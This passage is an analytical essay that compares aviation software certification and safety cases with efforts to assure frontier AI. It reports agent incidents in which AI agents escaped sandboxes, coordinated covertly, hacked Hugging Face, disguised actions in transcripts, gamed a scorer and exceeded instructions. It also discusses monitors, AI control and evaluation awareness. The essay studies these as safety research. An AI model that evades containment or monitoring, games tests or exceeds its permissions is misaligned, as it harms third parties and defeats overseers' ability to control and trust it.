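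This creates a problem for the theory, because Downer also holds that most lessons of experience are too specific to survive a change of design. If lessons from fighters carried over to an airliner with different software from a different company, experience is more transferable than he says. If they did not, the A320's software was new in the relevant sense, and something other than its service history made it dependable. He could answer that the basic architecture carried over and that this was the dangerous part, but then the theory needs a way to decide in advance which changes count as new. He mentions research in which many aviation engineers called the move to composite materials a radical innovation, and takes this as a sign of how cautiously the industry interprets the word. Without an independent measure of novelty, it is too easy to explain any success or failure by adjusting how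 large the change is said to have been.

### Faster development and newer designs

The explanations differ in what they imply for a company that wants to develop aircraft faster or build something less familiar.

| If the record is mainly due to | Faster development of a familiar design | A more novel design |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance under DO-178C | Little extra risk if developers still meet every objective | Few extra coding errors, but more mistakes in the requirements |
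| Service experience with stable designs | More risk, because new changes arrive before the fleet has tried out the last ones | Much more risk, however careful the checking |
| Backup computers and monitors | Little extra risk if the backups remain separate | More risk from unexpected interactions and shared misunderstandings |
| Pilots | Little extra risk if training keeps up | More risk, because crews meet failures they don't recognise |
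| Experienced companies with a lot to lose | More risk if deadlines begin to outweigh caution | More risk where the company's experience runs out |
| A standard revised in the light of practice | More risk if methods change faster than the standard | More risk until the next revision |

Every explanation in the table predicts some trouble with novel designs, so a crash of a radically new airliner would do little to show which one is right. Faster development of a familiar aircraft would be more informative. If the developers met every objective and the software still got worse, the standard would deserve less credit for the safety record. The A320 update that regulators made airlines remove in 2025 might be a small example, since it had passed certification and the older version apparently did not have the weakness. The two 737 MAX crashes are harder to interpret. The aircraft was the latest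 version of a very familiar design, from an experienced company, with trained pilots and software that met its requirements, so all of these safeguards were in some sense present but failed together.

The record can't separate the explanations, because the safeguards have nearly always been used together. No airline flies passengers in large jets with unassured software and good backups, or with assured software and no pilots, and it would be wrong to try either as an experiment. The outcome also hasn't varied between companies, software levels or editions of the standard, because no crashes have been ascribed to programs that departed from their requirements. Data on incidents and defects would help, but companies keep most of it private.

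Requirements vary more among small aircraft. According to an MIT thesis, *An analysis of current guidance in the certification of airborne software*, the FAA set up four tiers of approval for them and accepted less stringent requirements for the smaller ones, hoping that new equipment would prevent more deaths than its defects would cause. Congress has also told the FAA to streamline certification for large aircraft, mainly to speed up new safety technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. A researcher could compare software failures across the four tiers, but the smallest aircraft also tend to have fewer backups, less experienced pilots and no flight recorder. A higher failure rate among them could therefore have any of several causes, and investigators would have less chance of finding out which.

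## Whether such assurance can be given for AI systems

Engineers can use DO-178C only on software that meets certain conditions, which programmers of ordinary flight software meet almost without thinking. The software must have written requirements, and the code must trace to them. Tests that run all of the code must be a sign of thorough testing. The program that flies must be the one the engineers checked, and it must fly in situations they anticipated. Neural networks, the technology behind nearly all recent AI, meet some of these conditions and fail others.

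### A runway detector

Suppose the imaginary airliner has a camera in its nose and a program that finds the runway in each picture, so that a display can show the pilots whether they are lined up. Hand-written rules, such as looking for a long pale shape with straight sides, would soon fail because of snow, shadows and nearby roads. The engineers instead collect 100,000 photographs taken on approach, mark the four corners of the runway in each, and train a neural network on them.

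The network multiplies the brightness of the pixels by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. It repeats this on the new totals, layer after layer, until it produces the coordinates of the runway's four corners. The weights are random at first, so the answers are nonsense. Training software compares each answer with the marked corners and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of these adjustments, the network finds most runways, and the engineers freeze the weights.

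The engineers can write a high-level requirement for the detector, such as placing each corner within five pixels of its true position in daylight. They can't write the low-level requirements, because those would have to describe what a runway looks like pixel by pixel, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need a network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, engineers from two helicopter makers and an avionics company (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describe such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard‑coded from requirements". In effect, the photographs replace the low-level requirements, and a missing kind of photograph is much harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing requirement.

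Tracing is the next step to fail. Suppose the detector has five million weights and one requirement is that it find runways partly covered by snow. No identifiable group of weights implements that requirement, because nearly all of them contribute to every answer.

Tracing in the other direction also fails. If almost every runway in the training photographs had approach lights, the network may have learned to rely mostly on the lights and make errors at airfields without them. That would be an unintended function, like the forgotten routine that ran the fuel pumps whenever the computer started. Tracing would expose that routine, but the network's reliance on lights is spread over millions of numbers, so engineers would find it only if they thought to blank out the lights in some test pictures.

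Structural coverage is easy to achieve and almost worthless. The code consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph runs every statement. The main decision is whether a total is negative, and both outcomes occur thousands of times in that one photograph. Because this decision has only one condition, even MC/DC, the strictest measure, requires no further tests of it. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the detector useless but leave the coverage unchanged.

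They could instead record whether the tests have made each total both positive and negative. But 1,000 totals have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of signs, and no requirement specifies which ones matter.

DO-178C still works for the loops themselves, which are ordinary code. It also has objectives for data files, which formally include the weights. However, reviewers check a data file by comparing its values with the required ones, and no weight has a required value.

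The frozen detector does have a fixed configuration. It always gives the same answer to the same picture, and engineers can give it a version number like any other program. Retraining makes assurance difficult because it can change every weight, so evidence about the old version is of little use in assessing the new one. When programmers change one part of the fuel program, by contrast, they can work out which other parts the change affects and concentrate their checks there. Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI for *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, and one warned that every round of training could create new hazards.

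Engineers have to foresee the conditions of flight for ordinary software too, and the landing at Warsaw went wrong because they had missed some. For a network, they also have to show that the training examples represent those conditions in roughly the right proportions. MLEAP, a European research project initiated by EASA, found this difficult because it requires knowing exactly how common each phenomenon is, and the phenomena that matter most are often the rarest. Some of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees worried that flight data consists almost entirely of normal flights, so a network would be trained on few emergencies or none.

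### Accuracy and the one-in-a-billion target

Suppose the detector gets 99.9 per cent of its test pictures right. Rushby reads aircraft certification as relying on assurance to make it very probable that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Engineers cannot make that argument for the detector if its test errors include any that could matter. They have to argue instead from how often it fails, and testing cannot practically demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion. By the rule for failure-free tests, 30,000 independent pictures without a mistake would support a claim of about one error in 10,000, and successive pictures from the same approach are far from independent.

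One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees thought that certification would still be possible. The interviewee said that engineers fit light bulbs and screws with known failure rates, and could treat a network the same way if its performance met the aircraft's requirements. The comparison is weak when it comes to backups, because a second copy of the detector will fail on exactly the same picture as the first and so can't back it up as a second light bulb would.

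Still, an error in one picture need not endanger anyone. The system can track the runway over many pictures and reject a sudden jump, compare the result with satellite navigation, or warn the crew when a picture is unlike anything in the training set. If the pilots can also see the runway, the worst consequence of a wrong answer may be minor, and the detector needs much less assurance. A network could therefore be acceptable in an aircraft long before anyone can assure it to level A, as long as something else protects the aircraft from the network's errors.

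### Learning assurance

EASA has tried to design a substitute, called learning assurance, for the checks that no longer work. It is planned work to give confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from the aircraft's requirements to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for the network, making a W. The developers write requirements for the AI part and its data, collect and check the data, train the network and verify the result. They then put the trained network on the flight hardware and verify it again, because converting it to run there can change its behaviour.

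The developers may repeat training and testing many times before the aircraft flies. They must also define the operating conditions for the whole system and, separately, for the AI part. For example, if the airline will use the runway detector only when visibility is above five kilometres, the developers might train it on visibility down to three kilometres, so that the worst permitted weather is not at the edge of its training data.

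*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), a paper by researchers who want to extend the W, cites critics who accept the general process but say that some of EASA's objectives can only be verified by experiment and others cannot be verified at all. The paper also reports that the process applies only to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, as with the runway corners. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that score well.

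The company Daedalean worked with EASA to apply the W-shaped process to a visual landing system much like the imaginary detector. It found that traditional assurance frameworks did not suit machine learning and that no standard methods existed for evaluating how a network would perform in operation. Neither this study nor a second one on spotting other aircraft covered changes to a network after certification.

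The paper proposes a further loop, in which engineers use data from operations to re-evaluate the network and improve it. It acknowledges that this makes the requirements less fixed, and that an aircraft's hardware can't change as quickly as its software. The proposal makes it harder to separate assurance before service from learning during service. A training set is largely a record of past flights, so even a network that engineers assure entirely on the ground depends on operating experience in a way that the fuel program doesn't.

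### What regulators allow

According to Hayes and Skogstad, in 2025 both Europe and the United States restricted AI in aviation to systems that were not safety-critical, and neither allowed a system to keep learning in flight. An aircraft could gather new data on every flight, but engineers could use that data to change the software only through further development and recertification.

EASA sorts future uses of AI into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person in a team, and at level 3 it makes decisions itself, some of which nobody can override. A runway detector that only informs the pilots would be at level 1. EASA expected the first two levels to begin arriving now, but not the third before 2035.

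The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed once they are in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. It favours starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. It also warns against describing AI as though it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan, so a company cannot get a network approved by complying with it. American research on assurance methods is still at an early stage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

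SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing the nearest thing to a DO-178C for machine learning, a standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. They formed a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. The committee's first document, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning and what a new one would need.

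A draft of the new standard was open for public comment from August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In September, the committee told an FAA meeting that it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* slides, 2025). Even on that timetable, the work would not be complete in late 2026, because a EUROCAE working-group page gives targets of December 2026 for studies of human factors and information security, and June 2027 for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

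The committee allowed seven years for a first standard on the easier kind of learning. Will Hunt had noticed the same slowness in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a University of California, Berkeley report based on interviews with people who knew the industry. He looked for a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on safety to get AI into use before their competitors. He found little sign of one, and some evidence of a long, slow race toward greater safety, partly because of the industry's strict regulation. Little had changed five years later. Regulators kept networks out of critical roles because nobody could yet show that they were safe enough, and airlines could wait because they already had working aircraft.

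Some regulators Hayes and Skogstad interviewed doubted that this would last. An aircraft component may go through five years of research and testing, after which its makers prefer not to change it. One interviewee worried that AI suppliers would release new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in service.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A developer whose system doesn't fit the existing standard can write a safety case, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the runway detector, the main claim might be that the display is safe for daylight approaches to paved runways while a pilot watches the runway. The developer would divide this claim into smaller ones, such as that the detector rarely misplaces the runway by a dangerous amount and that pilots notice when it does. Each would need its own evidence,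 such as test results for the first and simulator trials for the second. A reader who doubted that pilots would notice could see how much of the argument depended on that claim.

A developer who instead complies with a standard such as DO-178C produces the evidence the standard lists, while the argument stays implicit. Rushby sees merit in both methods. A standard combines the experience of many people and lets developers know in advance what the regulator will accept.

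A safety case makes the argument visible and fits it to a particular system, which is a great advantage for unfamiliar technology. But its quality depends on the people who write it, and people who want their system approved tend to collect evidence in favour and overlook evidence against. Rushby therefore wants reviewers to search actively for reasons why the argument might be wrong.

The standard warning about safety cases is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that this had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the safety case left about 40 per cent of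 the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified, and the people who should have checked it let it through.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The safety case had become paperwork documenting what everyone already believed. The same danger exists for any system with a good record, including AI models whose predecessors caused no disaster.

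### OpenAI's proposal

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for some years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York still called the debate nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

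On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving its own agents, OpenAI adopted the idea for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines do not cover internal use of a model or its public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

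The technical part amounts to an argument with several lines of defence. Developers should first make the model less likely to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and training then makes it more likely to do so again. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to look for such flaws and remove them. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which a run may not continue.

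Developers should then assume that the model may still misbehave and contain it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. They should attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the same model to find its gaps. Finally, monitoring software should watch for misconduct and alert a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The Chinese journalist 卜 gives the fullest account of the organisational rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause all affected runs takes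 effect. After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with selected changes to find out what caused the behaviour, and the company should publish the findings.

Much of this resembles aviation practice. The dissenting report directly addresses the weakness that Rushby and Haddon-Cave identified, and it goes further than DO-178C, which requires a second person to check the work but not to argue against it. The leaders who hold vetoes are like the FAA's Designated Engineering Representatives, but with no FAA overseeing them. Investigations are also less independent than Annex 13 requires, because the company would be investigating itself.

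In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list but thought that completing all of it would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He disliked its reliance on enumerating risks, the method that failed to find the A320's landing problem. He also wanted any attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Aviation learned the value of near-miss reports from TWA Flight 514, whose crew had not been warned about United's near miss outside Washington.

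By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

### What the case would still lack

An assurance case for one training run might be built on the claim that the model will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. The evidence would include records of the reviewed training tasks, results of tests for deception and other misconduct, reports of attempts to break out of the sandbox, and measurements of how often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour. This evidence is useful, but it differs from the evidence for flight software in ways that counting the documents would not show.

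| Condition | Ordinary flight software | Frozen runway detector | Frontier model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Detailed enough to write code from | For the task as a whole, with examples in place of detail | Broad statements of how the model should behave |
| Traceability | From each requirement to code and back | To the data, but not to individual weights | To training tasks, but not to individual weights |
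| Meaningful coverage | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed configuration | Yes | Yes, until retraining | No, although developers can save and test versions |
| Known environment | Mostly | Defined, but hard to represent fully | Only as far as the sandbox holds |

The lack of a fixed configuration is the most awkward gap. Aviation regulators exclude systems that learn in flight, while OpenAI is trying to argue that a system is safe while it is still learning. Engineers can test a saved version thoroughly, but a few days later the training run will have produced a different one. This is why the proposal relies so heavily on containment and pausing, which don't depend on knowing exactly what the model has become.

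The sandbox also creates an operating environment that developers can describe, as EASA asks of a network in an aircraft. Describing the environment is much harder outside the sandbox. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026), a doctoral student at York, argues that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. Long says that trying to do this for advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. If developers draw the boundary too narrowly, they will miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they will have to answer for things they can't control. While a runway detector can only affect a display, an agent with internet access can affect almost anything connected to it. The agent's boundary therefore depends on what it can do, which is part of what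 the safety case has to establish.

Developers who use several layers of defence still need to know how reliable each one is. If the model misbehaves dangerously in one run in 100, the sandbox fails to contain it one time in 100, and the monitors miss it one time in 100, harm would occur in one run in a million if the failures were independent. They probably aren't, because a model capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions. In the worst case, all three fail together and the figure is still one in 100. Developers can test the monitors on known kinds of misconduct, but the results may not carry over to new kinds. Tests of the model's own behaviour may also mislead developers if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

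There is also no agreed figure for how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the severity of a failure determines both the acceptable risk and how much assurance a program needs. OpenAI proposes to tie safeguards to the model's capability instead, presumably because a general-purpose model has no single function whose failure could be graded by severity. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

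Altman and Brockman favour setting the thresholds with a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could agree on better measures. But a standards body only writes the rules, as SAE and EUROCAE do in aviation. Airliners also need approval from a regulator that can refuse it, and Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce their thresholds and what part governments would play.

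## The argument for iterative AI safety, premise by premise

Nobody can yet assure a frontier model the way engineers assure flight software, so a great deal depends on whether developers can make AI safe by correcting it as they go. The argument from aviation concludes that they can. It has four premises:

1. Airliners became very safe.
2. They did so mainly because people corrected failures that appeared in service.
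3. Developers can notice and correct AI failures in the same way.
4. The failures along the way will be tolerable.

LeCun's remarks about decades of fine-tuning depend on all four premises, but OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends only on those about AI. OpenAI's case could therefore be right even if this account of aviation is wrong.

The counter-argument starts from flight software:

1. Flight software became safe without software crashes to learn from.
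2. Assurance before flight achieved this.
3. Aviation therefore doesn't show that accidents are either necessary or sufficient for learning to make a technology safe.

### The choice of example

Few people deny that airliners became very safe, but a sceptic can object to the choice of example. LeCun's tweet about refinement named cars and rockets alongside turbojets. Engineers have refined cars for more than a century, yet road crashes still kill over a million people a year, so refinement evidently doesn't make every technology as safe as airliners.

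One reply is that cars have amateur drivers and crowded roads, and that aviation shows what refinement can achieve when everyone insists on safety. But if that is right, much of aviation's safety comes from regulators who can ground an aircraft and passengers who would stop buying tickets. The argument then works for AI only if its developers face similar pressure. In his conversation with LeCun, Thompson doubted that they do.

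### What flight software refutes

The premise that flight software became safe mainly because engineers corrected failures in service is harder to defend. Engineers learned to write code that meets its requirements without having any airliner crashes from coding errors to learn from. But they did correct whole fleets after the upsets of 2005, 2008 and 2025, and they learned something about what to require from the landing at Warsaw. Downer would give service experience even more credit. Nobody knows how much each source contributed, so the evidence doesn't support "mainly".

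It is much easier to accept a weaker premise, that correction in service was an important part of how airliners became safe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Airliners had already passed demanding checks before they were corrected in service, so AI developers who correct failures without such checks are copying only part of what aviation did.

The counter-argument is right that accidents were not necessary, at least for learning to avoid coding errors. Investigators had found no crashes caused by coding errors, so such crashes can't be what made the code dependable enough. The counter-argument therefore doesn't need the premise that assurance made it dependable. This helps because nobody can tell from the record how much was due to assurance and how much to backup computers, pilots and cautious companies.

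Flight software can't show whether accidents are enough to make later flights safer, because its engineers had no such crashes to learn from, but other parts of aviation's history are more informative. The Lion Air crash of October 2018 did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March, although the same software function contributed to both. Crews flew working aircraft into the ground for decades before regulators required a warning system, and a crew did so again at Cali in an aircraft that had the system. An accident makes later flights safer only if somebody finds the cause, devises a remedy and gets it into other aircraft in time.

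The counter-argument weakens the claim that a technology has to go through a period of disasters, but it does little to weaken the claim that developers should release systems gradually and learn from small failures. Flight software developers did learn from failed tests, corrections in service and incidents short of accidents.

### The Hugging Face incident

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether developers can notice and correct AI failures as aviation does its own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the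 risks of advanced AI.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages and used the store to reach the internet.

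Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they had wrongly inferred that it would check how they got their answers.

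The trouble had begun two months earlier. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs try to get around their restrictions and start leaving notes for one another |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
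| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI cuts off the agents' access and blocks the routes it has found |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and within about a day agents find another route to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and discloses its role |

People who favour iteration can point out that OpenAI discovered the problem without a catastrophe and learned a lot from it. The company found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. It is now training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. A good accident report likewise identifies a cause specific enough for engineers to act on.

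However, OpenAI had several chances to learn this with less harm. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Before TWA Flight 514 crashed, a warning about the same landing approach had also failed to reach the people who needed it.

The incident also supports people who want more assurance beforehand. OpenAI already had software that monitored its agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even without an accident, it was foreseeable that monitoring would be useful in tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off.

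### The pauses that followed

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. Experts whom Fortune consulted said the investigation had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing.

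In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it also disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

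Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before training restarted. It did not find a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This was iteration as well as assurance, because OpenAI deliberately provoked failures and corrected them.

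Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described more weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

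The September incident did much less damage than the one in July, as we would expect if the corrections were working. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and in September the model got out despite the safeguards OpenAI had added in August.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported their models hacking real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI attributes at least one case involving its own model to a misconfiguration rather than a sophisticated escape. An outside company had accidentally connected its test to the internet, and the model attacked a real website whose name happened to match the made-up name of the target. Developers can prevent this kind of mistake with the shared reports and checklists that Higgins recommends.

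### Failures that the system looks for

The repairs of 5 and 6 July failed in a way that has no close parallel in flight software. When Boeing's supplier corrected the 777's software in 2005, other flaws may have remained, but nothing was looking for them, so they could matter only if the right combination of events occurred by chance. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but agents that were trying to get out found another within about a day.

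Failure rates mean much less in this situation. If the combination of conditions that exposes the missing brackets in the imaginary fuel program is rare, they might cause a failure only once in a million flights. An agent that wanted the pumps to run at the wrong time could choose that combination and succeed on its first attempt.

Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, which means designing safeguards that would hold even if an AI tried to defeat them. He argues in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* that the closest analogy is a company's defence against its own employees. A bank has to give its tellers access to accounts, even though some may steal. A developer likewise has to give an AI enough access to be useful, and more access means more danger.

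Shlegeris considers aircraft safety a weaker analogy, partly because safety engineers mostly deal with unexpected interactions among many parts they understand. An AI system has few parts that anyone designed, and people poorly understand how those parts work. One reader objected that a model has a vast number of parts if you count its parameters. Shlegeris replied that thinking about single parameters doesn't help much in analysing the risk. His other reason is that aircraft don't try to defeat their safeguards.

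A developer has some advantages over a bank. It can watch everything an AI does, retrain it quickly and set realistic traps for it. But it knows less about the AI's motives, and the AI's copies are likely to share the same faults. Shlegeris points out that spies will not make up 90 per cent of a large company's staff, but every copy of a model might be untrustworthy. Having a random colleague check someone's work is therefore a good defence against a few dishonest employees, but having one copy of a model check another is not a good defence against an untrustworthy model. The backup computer on Ariane 5 had the same weakness because it was identical to the main one.

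The July incident supports part of this view. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics, so copies of one model do not always act alike.

The incident is a weaker match for the idea of an insider working against the company. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Whenever they gave a motive in their reasoning, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They were more like employees cheating on a bonus scheme than spies, though Hugging Face suffered the break-in whatever their motive.

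Giving up the aviation analogy also means losing safety engineering's way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. Shlegeris considers it the most methodical way to make that argument. He knows of no equivalent for insider threats, where companies seem to rely on checklists, common sense and mock attacks.

### Evidence that the system can change

An accident investigator can usually trust that the aircraft did not tamper with its flight recorder, but Wijk and colleagues could not assume that their agents had left the transcripts intact. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions by making it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples they saw were small in scale, but a more thorough disguise would be harder to find.

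A developer who misses a failure during training may also make it more common. The flaw in the 777's software stayed the same for the years it went unnoticed. By contrast, OpenAI found that agents in one training run were increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

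Investigators need enough time and independence to discover such things. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope.

A LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted investigators to have the same access as the US National Transportation Safety Board. METR has called for independent investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the remedies address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

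AI developers have one great advantage over accident investigators, who can't repeat a crash thousands of times to see which change would have prevented it. Developers can run the same model again under slightly different conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

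### Systems that behave differently when tested

These experiments are useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Aircraft testing doesn't have this problem, though a test flight may differ from an airline flight in other important ways.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a measurement of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in a single experimental training run. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently. But if the measurement relies on the model's written reasoning, it can miss cases where the model recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

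Evaluation awareness becomes a serious problem when a model recognises nearly all of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, testers will measure 0.01 per cent and underestimate the danger a hundredfold. More tests of the same kind will make them more confident in the wrong figure. A recognition rate of a fifth is therefore less worrying than the prospect that the rate will keep rising, which would also make the traps that Shlegeris recommends less informative.

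Some of the agents in July had read the research paper and code behind their test. OpenAI calls the agents' reasoning about the scorer "metagaming". This reasoning made their behaviour worse, because many kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the correct answers, without improving their scores. Awareness of a test can therefore produce misbehaviour as well as hide it. The agents' written reasoning often revealed what they were doing, so monitors that read it can still catch a lot of misbehaviour.

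### The pace of change

Generations of airliners are far enough apart for lessons from one to inform the next. By contrast, OpenAI began training the model behind most of the July attack in May or June. The company may learn faster than an aircraft manufacturer because it can change its safeguards within days and run tens of thousands of agents in one experiment. But a more capable model can make those lessons obsolete.

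OpenAI gives an example from another of its models, which could work towards a goal for a long time. When earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and reported back to the user, but this one often kept trying to get round those limits. The earlier models had barely tested the sandbox, so years of experience with them would have made it look secure without showing that it was.

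People who expect gradual progress can answer that the weakness was found in the new model before anything much more dangerous arrived. This reply is good if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and developers finish correcting each one before they train the next. OpenAI paused to try to keep to that order. A developer that fears falling behind competitors has a reason not to pause. Aircraft manufacturers mostly didn't face this choice because aviation moved slowly.

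### Failures that leave nobody to learn

The deaths Higgins counts came in separate accidents, and after each one investigators and manufacturers were still there to learn from it and apply the lesson to other aircraft. The premise that failures along the way will be tolerable is false if one AI failure could be too large for anyone to recover from.

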